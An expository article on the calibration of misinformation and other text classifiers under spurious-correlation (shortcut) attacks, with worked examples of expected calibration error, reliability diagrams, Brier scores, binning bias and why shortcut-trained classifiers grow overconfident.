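# Calibration of text classifiers under spurious-correlation attacks

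## Text classifiers, confidence scores and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or real news and misinformation. A classifier that looks for something a content moderator cares about is usually called a detector. For each text, a detector returns a label and a confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to that label. A platform can use the confidence to decide how to handle a post, for example by hiding it automatically at 0.99 and sending it to a human reviewer at 0.6. This only works if the detector is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, about 80% of all predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

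In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained misinformation detectors on texts in which a superficial cue, such as tone, correlated with the label, then tested them on texts in which that correlation was reversed. The detectors' confidence rose while their predictions got worse. Lower confidence on unfamiliar material would be more useful to moderators, because the detector could then send doubtful cases to a person. Explaining this calibration failure requires knowing where the confidence score comes from and what kind of cue can distort it.

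### From a text to a confidence score

A classifier must first turn text into numbers, and the simplest way is to count words. Wang and Culotta (2020) use a classifier of this type as an illustration in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*. Training gives every word in the vocabulary a weight, and a text's score is the sum of the weights of its words. For example, with hypothetical weights of +1.5 for "miracle", +1.1 for "cure" and −0.6 for "trial", where positive means "more likely fake", a text that contains each word once and otherwise only words of weight zero scores 2.0.

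Most current detectors use a neural network in place of the word count. The network converts the text into a long list of numbers that also reflects word order and context, and its last layer computes one raw score for each label. These raw scores, or logits, can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

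Here $z_k$ is the raw score of label $k$, the sum runs over all labels, and $T$ is a positive number called the temperature, which is 1 by default. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The classifier predicts the label with the largest probability, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines that probability as the confidence.

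Suppose a detector gives a post a raw score of 2.5 for "fake" and 0.5 for "real". At temperature $T = 1$ the exponentials are 12.18 and 1.65, so the probability of "fake" is 12.18 / 13.83, or 0.88. At $T = 2$ the scores shrink to 1.25 and 0.25, and the confidence drops to 0.73. At $T = 0.5$ they grow to 5 and 1, and the confidence rises to 0.98. The label is "fake" every time, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order. A very high temperature pushes the probabilities towards equality (0.5 each with two labels), and a temperature near zero pushes the confidence towards 1. To repair calibration, Guo and colleagues fit $T$ after training, a method known as temperature scaling.

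With two labels only the difference between the scores matters. The logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, called the log-odds, works out as exactly that difference divided by the temperature:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{fake}}}{1-p_{\text{fake}}} = \frac{z_{\text{fake}} - z_{\text{real}}}{T}$$

The post above has log-odds of 2 at $T = 1$. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, log-odds of 1 to 0.73, and log-odds of 4 to 0.98. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence add up. If the wording of a post contributes 2 and an unrelated feature contributes another 2, the total is 4, and the confidence rises from 0.88 to 0.98. If the second feature contributes −2 instead, the total is 0 and the confidence falls to 0.5.

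This calculation does not check the confidence against how often the detector is right. It depends only on the difference between the raw scores, so 102.5 and 100.5 give the same 0.88 as 2.5 and 0.5. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the detector has no output for "neither label fits" or "this text resembles nothing in the training data", and with two labels its confidence cannot fall below 0.5. Confidence is also easy to confuse with the probability of "fake". A post with a 0.1 probability of being fake gets the label "real" with confidence 0.9. The outputs have the form of probabilities, but whether they behave like probabilities has to be measured, usually with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

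### Shortcuts and legitimate cues

Suppose a platform trains a misinformation detector on a few thousand posts labeled by fact-checkers. Most of the false posts are angry or alarming, and most of the true ones, many of them copied from news agencies, are even-tempered. Negative tone then predicts falsehood fairly well, and the detector can perform well by learning little else. But tone does not determine whether a claim is true, so the detector later flags a furious but accurate post about a polluted river and passes a cheerful one that recommends a useless cancer cure.

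Tone in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label true. Wan and colleagues also treat sentiment as a shortcut, reasoning that neither positive nor negative emotion causally determines whether content is true. The problem is worse in toxicity detectors. Wang and Culotta point out that words for certain ethnic groups can go with the label "toxic" because those groups are often harassed, so a classifier may treat an ordinary comment about the group as abuse.

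The usual way of testing a classifier does not reveal any of this. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part they set aside. These test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so the angry posts in them are also mostly false and the shortcut works just as well. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a rule that does well on test data that resemble the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, the task is to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and the stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner. A rule based on shape, one based on the number of white pixels and one based on position each separate the pictures. As long as every test picture follows the same pattern, all three rules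 have the same accuracy.

Wang and Culotta propose an all-else-equal test for whether a word is a genuine cue. A word passes if, with the rest of the sentence held fixed, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the choice of label. In film reviews, "wonderful" passes. "Spielberg" also appears mostly in positive reviews, but it fails because replacing it with another director's name doesn't change the verdict on the film. The test also applies to misinformation. Wan and colleagues give "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki" as an example of a false claim, and replacing "Thessaloniki" with "Athens" makes it true.

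The test needs care with words that matter only in combination. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because removing it from "vaccines do not cause autism" reverses the truth of the sentence, but its presence in a post does not determine whether the post is true. A good detector has to use "not", and goes wrong only if it ignores the rest of the sentence when doing so. Joshi and colleagues call any feature with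 low sufficiency spurious, including negation, and they concede that on a strict reading this makes nearly every feature in language spurious. The useful definition of a shortcut for calibration is narrower and covers only features that score low on both.

Some cues are weak but legitimate. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) describes credibility signals, such as the author's reputation and references to outside sources, as heuristics that together help journalists judge how far to trust a text. None of these signals makes a claim true. An accurate article is just as accurate with its references deleted, so a reputation or a reference fails the all-else-equal test, as tone does. The case for using such cues anyway is that people who check their facts tend to have something to cite, so the association should hold outside the training data.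 That distinguishes these cues from shortcuts, which fit the common intuition about spurious correlations given in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), that they are features useful in the training data but unreliable in general.

People will disagree about individual cues. The 2023 paper on credibility signals includes emotional language as a signal, while Wan and colleagues treat sentiment as a shortcut, though they acknowledge that earlier work used it to improve detection. Both positions are defensible, but treating sentiment as a shortcut makes more sense for a moderation system, because an author who wants to get past the detector can change the tone of a post in seconds.

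Training-data statistics alone cannot show whether an attribute is irrelevant to the task. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding shortcuts automatically, define a spurious correlation as a label $y$ and an attribute $a$ for which $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$, meaning that the attribute changes the probability of the label. This inequality holds for both "wonderful" and "Spielberg", so judging relevance requires another source of information. UNMASK relies largely on a large language model, which it asks for surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task.

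Ravuru and Srivastava rightly distinguish a correlation in the data from a classifier's use of it. In MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, but a classifier trained on MNLI may not rely on "never". To test whether a classifier relies on a pattern, they remove the pattern from a text while keeping the meaning, then check whether the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

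### The spurious-correlation attack

The experiments on calibration mostly do not wait for a shortcut to turn up. They plant one. Give each text a label $y$, which is 0 for real and 1 for misinformation, and a second number $e$ for some surface factor, say 0 for a calm tone and 1 for a negative one. In a spurious-correlation attack most training texts have $e = y$ and most test texts have $e \neq y$. The four possible combinations look like this:

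| | $y = 0$ (real) | $y = 1$ (misinformation) |
|---|---|---|
| $e = 0$ (calm tone) | Aligned: "The council has repaired the bridge." | Misaligned: "Lemon juice gently clears up measles." |
| $e = 1$ (negative tone) | Misaligned: "The council finally bothered to repair that wretched bridge." | Aligned: "They let children suffer when lemon juice cures measles!" |

In aligned texts the shortcut predicts the true label, and in misaligned texts it predicts the wrong one. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) calls these "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" samples, and Wang and Culotta call them the majority and minority groups. Each row of the table holds one aligned and one misaligned text with the same tone and opposite labels. The 2026 paper identifies such pairs as the ones a classifier is most likely to confuse, because the two texts share the feature that training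 rewarded and differ only in what the classifier should have learned.

The attack changes only how tone and label are paired. Let $r$ be the share of texts with $e = y$, the same for real and fake texts, and let half of all texts be fake. Then half of all texts have a negative tone, whatever $r$ is. Moving from $r = 0.95$ in training to $r = 0.05$ at test time therefore leaves the proportions of fake texts and negative texts unchanged, so monitoring either proportion would not reveal the attack. The accuracy of a detector that used only tone would fall from 95% to 5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

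In their formal description, Wan and colleagues use the extreme case, with $e = y$ throughout training and $e \neq y$ throughout testing. They obtain the texts in two ways. In the first, they use a separate classifier to label the tone of each text in an existing dataset, then split the dataset so that the pairing of $e$ and $y$ differs between training and test. In the second, they have a language model rewrite every text twice, once with $e = 0$ and once with $e = 1$, and pick the version that the design requires. The rewriting must leave $y$ unchanged. If a calmer version of a false story dropped the false claim, a detector that called it real would be correct but would be marked wrong.

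A partial correlation is more realistic. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) insert the word "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rises by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. In the training data, they multiply these probabilities by a strength $\lambda$ of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6. To reverse the correlation, they make an "anti-test set" in which one-star reviews always contain the word and five-star reviews never do.

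Researchers use this set-up in two different ways. Wan and colleagues use it to model an adversary who has a language model rewrite misinformation so that existing detectors miss it. This design is generous to the adversary, who would have to shape the training data or at least know which cue already goes with the label there. People who write misinformation also control only their own posts. They can supply calm false posts, but the angry true ones come from other people, who are not trying to fool anybody.

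The set-up also serves as a stress test, even without an adversary. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes shifted performance evaluations, in which the tester measures performance on a distribution that differs from the training distribution in one specified way. Reversing the pairing of $e$ and $y$ is a severe shift of this kind. A detector that ignores tone loses no performance, and the loss grows with reliance on tone, so the drop indicates how much the detector relied on it. The test is useful even if the relationship between tone and truth never fully reverses on a real platform. Joshi and colleagues warn that a specially built test set can introduce other features that were rare in training, in which case part of the drop has nothing to do with the shortcut. The rewriting experiments are less exposed to this problem than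 most, since the same language model rewrites both the training and test texts.

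## What expected calibration error and reliability diagrams measure

Guo and colleagues express perfect calibration as a condition on every level of confidence $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. We cannot check directly on a test set whether this holds, because confidence is continuous and only one text may have a confidence of, say, 0.8137. The accuracy at that confidence is then either 0 or 1. The standard workaround is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence.

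Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of that difference, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is their number, $n$ is the total number of predictions across all $M$ bins, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence differs from accuracy by five percentage points on average. Papers usually credit ECE to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht's *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), which dealt with binary classifiers.

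Using 15 equal-width bins, Guo and colleagues found ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 for most of the image and document classifiers they tested. Their film review classifier had an ECE of 0.066. One for Reuters news articles had an ECE below 0.01, but it also made very few mistakes.

A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The classifier is overconfident in bins whose points fall below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose points fall above it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains. A point far from the diagonal may represent three texts or three thousand, so the diagram needs a histogram of confidence beside it.

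### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, a misinformation detector labels 1,000 texts before a spurious-correlation attack and another 1,000 after it. To keep the arithmetic short, the detector gives only two levels of confidence in each set.

| | Confidence | Texts | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | +0.05 | 0.030 |
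| Before | 0.65 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.020 |
| After | 0.97 | 900 | 90 | 0.10 | +0.87 | 0.783 |
| After | 0.65 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | +0.35 | 0.035 |

Before the attack, the detector classifies 820 texts correctly, an accuracy of 0.82, with a mean confidence of 0.83. The signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is only 0.01. The ECE is larger, at 0.05, because it uses absolute values, so overconfidence in one bin does not cancel underconfidence in the other. In the reliability diagram, one point lies slightly below the diagonal at the right and the other lies slightly above it nearer the middle.

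After the attack, accuracy is 0.12 and mean confidence is 0.938. Both bins are overconfident, so their gaps do not cancel, and the signed gap and the ECE are both 0.818. The two points now lie far below the diagonal, and the line through them slopes downwards because the higher-confidence predictions are less accurate (0.10) than the lower-confidence ones (0.30).

The jump from 0.05 to 0.818 comes mostly from lost accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.70, while mean confidence rose by only 0.108. Together, these changes increased the signed gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.808, with the drop in accuracy accounting for about seven eighths of the increase.

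### What accuracy alone forces

How much of an ECE can come from accuracy alone? Three inequalities answer this, and all of them follow from the formula in a line or two. Write $w_m$ for the share of predictions in bin $m$. An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m w_m\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr|$$

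ECE is therefore at least as large as the absolute value of the signed gap. The two are equal when no bin's error cancels another's, as in the example after the attack.

With two labels, mean confidence is at least 0.5, so

$$\text{ECE} \ge 0.5 - \text{accuracy}$$

The tone-only detector with 5% accuracy on reversed texts has an ECE of at least 0.45, even if it gives every text the lowest possible confidence. In the worked example, accuracy is 0.12, so ECE is at least 0.38 at any level of confidence. This lower bound no longer constrains ECE once accuracy reaches 50%.

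The remaining inequality limits how much of an ECE can be overconfidence. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that the calibration error of a two-label classifier splits exactly into an overconfident part and an underconfident part. The binned version splits the same way, because each bin's mean confidence is above its accuracy, below it or equal to it. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so

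$$\sum_{m:\ \text{conf}_m > \text{acc}_m} w_m(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m) \;\le\; \sum_{m:\ \text{conf}_m > \text{acc}_m} w_m(1 - \text{acc}_m) \;\le\; 1 - \text{accuracy}$$

The overconfident part of ECE cannot be larger than the error rate, so if a detector makes few mistakes but has a large ECE, most of that ECE must come from underconfidence.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied guard models, which are language models that classify another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. On a set of prompts designed to get past safety rules, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. F1 equals 2C / (2C + E), where C is the number of correctly flagged prompts and E is the total number of errors. If the score is for the "unsafe" label, an F1 of 92.8% allows an error rate of at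 most 13.4%. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from underconfidence. On other prompts, however, the paper found that guard models generally tend to be overconfident.

Bihani and Rayz's *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) reports similarly puzzling results for five fine-tuned language models on SST-2, a collection of positive and negative film reviews. The ECE values lie between 0.44 and 0.47, while the F1 scores work out to between 0.90 and 0.95. For DeBERTa, with an ECE of 0.47 and an F1 of 0.95, the inequalities imply a mean confidence of no more than about 0.63, which would be oddly low for a fine-tuned language model.

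A more likely explanation, though only a guess, is that the program used the probability of one fixed label as the confidence, instead of the probability of the predicted label. On a roughly balanced dataset, a good classifier would then appear to have almost no confidence in half its predictions while getting nearly all of them right, and the ECE would be just under 0.5. The same models have an ECE of 0.01 on news articles with four topic labels, so the problem, if there is one, seems to affect only some tasks.

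*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) shows that a classifier with $K$ labels and accuracy $q$ has an ECE of at most $1 - q/K$. An attacker reaches this maximum by pushing the confidence of every wrong prediction to 1 and of every correct one to the minimum, $1/K$, without changing any predicted labels. For the detector before the attack, with two labels and an accuracy of 0.82, the maximum is 0.59, so its ECE can rise from 0.05 to 0.59 with accuracy unchanged.

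ECE can also rise while confidence falls. Suppose the detector's accuracy drops from 0.82 to 0.12 and its mean confidence drops from 0.83 to 0.60. The ECE is then at least 0.48, almost ten times the original value. A rise in ECE alone is therefore not evidence that confidence rose. Anyone who claims that a shortcut made a detector more confident has to report mean confidence, and should report accuracy with it.

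### Accuracy, ranking and the Brier score

Accuracy is the fraction of labels that are correct, regardless of confidence. A detector that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.6 is accurate but badly underconfident, with an ECE of 0.3.

Another common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake text gets a higher probability of "fake" than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every fake text ranks above every real one, 0.5 means the ranking is uninformative, and a value near 0 means the ranking is backwards. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling does not change it for a two-label detector, though it can change the detector's ECE a lot.

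A medical example shows this in practice. *Machine learning prediction of deep vein thrombosis before staged surgery* describes a classifier whose probabilities needed adjusting. Recalibration left its AUROC unchanged and reduced its Brier score from 0.135 to 0.116. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

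For a misinformation detector, $p_i$ is the probability of "fake" for text $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the text is fake and 0 if it is real. A lower score is better. Better calibration lowers the score, but so does better separation of fake texts from real ones. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) write the score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. Miscalibration is how much recalibrating the probabilities would improve the score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated probabilities score than a constant forecast, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

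A detector can be calibrated but useless. Suppose 10% of posts on a platform are misinformation, and a detector gives every post a 0.1 probability of being fake without reading it. It labels every post "real" with confidence 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0, but it never catches a fake post. The table below compares this detector with the worked example, assuming that half of the example's texts are fake and that the example's detector is equally accurate when it predicts "fake" and when it predicts "real".

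| Detector | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example before the attack | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Example after the attack | 0.12 | 0.818 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Same 0.1 for every post | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The useless detector has the best accuracy, ECE and Brier score in the table. Its AUROC of 0.50 means that it ranks posts no better than chance. Its Brier score of 0.09 reveals the problem only when compared with the last column, which shows that a constant forecast gets the same score on data with so few fake posts. Brier scores from datasets with different shares of fake texts are not comparable without that reference.

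If moderators review the hundred most suspicious posts each day, the classifier only needs to rank posts well, but if a platform acts on every post whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, the classifier also needs to be calibrated. *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* gives the same reason for measuring calibration, since a hospital might contact every nurse whose predicted chance of leaving exceeds 30%.

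### Bins and small test sets

ECE is an estimate, and its value depends on choices unrelated to the detector, such as the number of bins. Wide bins can hide errors because overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel inside them. In the example, using a single bin from 0.5 to 1 lowers the ECE before the attack from 0.05 to 0.01.

Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. If a perfectly calibrated detector assigns confidence 0.8 to all 25 texts in a bin, the bin's accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.064 on average by chance alone. ECE takes the absolute value of this difference, so deviations in either direction add to the error. If all the bins look like this one, the detector gets an ECE of about 0.06 despite being perfectly calibrated. With 2,500 texts per bin, the ECE falls to about 0.006. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) makes the more general point that the usual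 estimate is above zero on a finite sample even when the true binned error is zero, and that subtracting an approximation of this bias improves the estimate.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation. They fitted curves to the outputs of real image classifiers, generated artificial predictions with a known calibration error, and compared the estimates with the known values. The bias was larger for better-calibrated classifiers.

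They also tested how large an error must be for an evaluator to tell it from chance. With fewer than 500 samples, they could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10%, and detecting a 2% error took more than 10,000 samples. They used squared gaps, so these thresholds apply only roughly to the ECE defined here. Even so, a difference between 0.03 and 0.05 on a test set of a few hundred texts means very little. The problem gets worse when an evaluator computes ECE separately for aligned and misaligned texts, since 1,000 texts with a 95% correlation between tone and label include only about 50 misaligned ones.

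The placement of the bins also matters. Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 evenly. With two labels, the lower half of that range is always empty, so only 8 of the usual 15 bins can contain anything, and a confident detector puts most of its predictions in the last one. Equal-mass bins each contain the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found equal-mass bins consistently less biased, though equal-width bins were still the common practice. They also found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, later derived upper bounds on the bias for both kinds of bins and the number of bins that minimises it.

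Reliability diagrams are just as sensitive to the number of bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. Their alternative, CORP, chooses the bins automatically. It assumes that the true frequency of an event never falls as the forecast probability rises, and it merges neighbouring groups of forecasts wherever the observed frequency does fall. It can also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecast would stray by chance. Roelofs and colleagues use a related assumption in their estimator, which adds bins as long as accuracy does not fall from one bin to the next.

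That assumption is reasonable on ordinary test data, but a spurious-correlation attack can break it. In the worked example after the attack, accuracy is lower at confidence 0.97 than at 0.65. Applying CORP to the detector's confidence would merge the two points into one flat line at an accuracy of 0.12. The ECE would still be 0.818, since both bins are overconfident, but the downward slope would disappear from the diagram. That slope is the clearest visible sign that the detector's predictions are backwards, so a plain binned diagram is the better choice for reversed test data.

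Berta and colleagues measure calibration error without bins, as the amount by which the best possible recalibration would reduce a suitably chosen loss. Their method fits a recalibration on part of the test set, measures the improvement on the rest, and repeats this until every text has been used once for measurement. A poorly fitted recalibration improves the loss less than the best one would, so the estimate is too low on average. In a benchmark of 176 two-label classifiers with known calibration error, most of the estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring were too high in 69% to 98% of trials. Variants of the new method were too high in 13% to 34%.

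Ordinary ECE is still useful for detectors with two labels. In the same benchmark, ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default version of the new method. The benchmark used tabular data instead of text, and most of its classifiers were well calibrated, with a median error of 0.012. Bias matters most when errors are that small. It can easily distort a comparison between two detectors on ordinary test data, but it cannot explain a jump from 0.05 to 0.818 on a test set of 1,000 texts.

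The calibration slope, another measure that needs no bins, distinguishes exaggerated evidence from reversed evidence, which ECE treats alike. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* reports the slope alongside ECE. The evaluator fits a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the true outcome from the classifier's log-odds. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 is consistent with perfect calibration, a slope between 0 and 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a negative slope means that the evidence is reversed. For the worked example after the attack, under the same assumptions as in the table of detectors, the slope is about −0.64.

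### One label or all labels

ECE looks only at the label that the classifier predicts. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticises this and proposes static calibration error (SCE), which checks the probability of every label. For each label it sorts the texts into bins by that label's probability, compares the mean probability with the share of texts that really have the label, and averages the results over the $K$ labels:

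$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

Here $n_{bk}$ is the number of texts in bin $b$ for label $k$, $N$ is the total number of texts, acc is the share of texts in the bin whose true label is $k$, and conf is their mean predicted probability for $k$. Adaptive calibration error, which the same paper introduces, replaces the equal-width bins with bins that contain equal numbers of predictions.

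ECE and SCE can differ even with two labels, where the probability of "real" is just 1 minus the probability of "fake". Suppose a detector labels 500 posts "fake" and 500 posts "real", all with confidence 0.8, and 90% of the "fake" labels and 70% of the "real" labels are correct. ECE puts all 1,000 predictions in one bin, where the accuracy is 0.8, so it equals 0. SCE separates the two groups and equals 0.1. A moderator who took the 0.8 confidence at face value would trust the "fake" labels too little and the "real" labels too much.

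Readers should also check how a paper's software computes SCE. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that a widely used implementation departs from the original definition by combining the labels within each bin before taking the difference, so errors on different labels can cancel. In the example above, the posts with a 0.8 probability of "fake" and those with a 0.8 probability of "real" would share a bin again, and the result would again be 0.

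## Why a classifier trained on a shortcut becomes more confident

A shortcut raises a classifier's confidence for the same reason that any strong evidence would. It nearly always points to the right label in the training data, so the classifier learns to give it a large weight. While that correlation holds, the classifier's confidence can match its accuracy exactly. If the correlation reverses, the weight stays the same, and confidence no longer matches accuracy.

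### The two-cue detector

Suppose half of all posts are fake, and a misinformation detector uses two yes-or-no cues. The genuine cue is whether the post's main claim contradicts an encyclopedia. This cue is right for 80% of posts, so it adds log(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 to the log-odds of the label it indicates. The shortcut is tone, which matches the label in 99% of training posts and so adds log(0.99/0.01) = 4.595. The cues are independent given the label, meaning that among fake posts the encyclopedia check is right equally often whether the tone is calm or angry, and the same is true among real posts. The detector can therefore add the two contributions.

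With the genuine cue alone, the detector gives every post a confidence of 0.80 and is right 80% of the time. With both cues, the log-odds are 4.595 + 1.386 = 5.981 when the cues agree and 4.595 − 1.386 = 3.209 when they disagree. Tone outweighs the encyclopedia check in both cases, so the predicted label is always the one that tone suggests. For 1,000 posts, the results are as follows:

| | Confidence | Posts, tone as in training | Correct | Posts, tone always reversed | Correct |
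|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 0.997 | 794 | 792 | 200 | 0 |
| Cues disagree | 0.961 | 206 | 198 | 800 | 0 |

On posts like those in training, the detector is right on 792 of the 794 posts where its confidence is 0.997 and on 198 of the 206 where its confidence is 0.961, so it is perfectly calibrated at both levels. Its accuracy is 99% and its mean confidence is 0.99. Kina and Petersen (2026) argue in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* that ordinary training in effect calibrates each shortcut group to its own share of positive cases, here 99% fake among angry posts and 1% among calm ones.

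Reversing the tone of every post brings the detector's accuracy to 0%, because it still predicts the label that tone indicates. The cues agree only for the 20% of posts where the encyclopedia check is also wrong, so the mean confidence is 0.2 × 0.997 + 0.8 × 0.961 = 0.97. The signed gap and the ECE are both 0.97.

| Detector | Test posts | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine cue only | Either kind | 80% | 0.80 |
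| Both cues | Tone as in training | 99% | 0.99 |
| Both cues | Tone always reversed | 0% | 0.97 |

Confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.99 during training because the shortcut is strong evidence on the training data. Accuracy falls later, when the correlation reverses. The statement "confidence rises while accuracy falls" therefore compares the first and last rows of the table, which describe two differently trained detectors. Within the detector that uses both cues, the reversal slightly lowers mean confidence, from 0.99 to 0.97.

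Wan and colleagues found that confidence increases as predictions get worse. They compared calibration before and after planting a shortcut, which changed the training texts as well as the test texts, so their result does not mean that a detector already in use becomes more confident when someone starts to fool it. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) also attribute the effect to training. They argue that a shortcut gives a network an easier decision rule, which makes high confidence easier to reach.

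The reversal barely changes mean confidence, but it has a larger effect on how confidence is distributed. Before the reversal, 79% of posts get a confidence of 0.997, and afterwards only 20% do. A platform that automatically hides or approves posts above 0.99 would make about three quarters fewer automatic decisions. The drop occurs because the genuine cue now usually contradicts the tone. A detector that used only tone would give every post a confidence of 0.99 both before and after the reversal.

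### Why the scores keep growing

In the two-cue detector, the weights come straight from the frequencies. A real classifier learns its weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label. With two labels, the loss on one text is

$$\ell(m) = \log\left(1 + e^{-m}\right)$$

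where $m$ is the log-odds of the true label. The loss is 0.127 at $m = 2$, 0.018 at $m = 4$ and 0.0003 at $m = 8$. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a classifier that already labels a text correctly can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident.

Mistakes on the training posts stop this growth. If the two-cue detector increased the weight of tone from 4.595 to 10, its loss would fall almost to zero on the 99% of training posts that are aligned, but it would be much higher on each misaligned post. The mean loss would rise from 0.048 to 0.092. The frequencies in the data therefore determine the best weights, which are 1.386 and 4.595.

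The weight on tone has no limit when the shortcut matches the label in every training text, as in the formal set-up of Wan and colleagues, because a larger weight always reduces the loss. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) distinguishes these two cases for gradient descent on this loss. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, the weights settle at a unique finite optimum. If the data are linearly separable, meaning some weighted sum of the features classifies every training example correctly, only the ratios between the weights settle.

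Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in the separable case. After $t$ steps, the vector of weights is

$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}}\log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the max-margin solution, the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its true label. For almost all datasets, the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ stays bounded, so the weights grow without limit, but only logarithmically. With a single cue that is always right and a learning rate of 1, the log-odds after $t$ steps are roughly $\log t$, so confidence is about 0.99 after 100 steps and 0.9999 after 10,000.

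Doubling all the weights of such a classifier has the same effect as halving the temperature, so confidence rises and no predicted label changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training on separable data similarly, with the optimiser mostly making the weights larger and only slowly turning them towards the max-margin direction.

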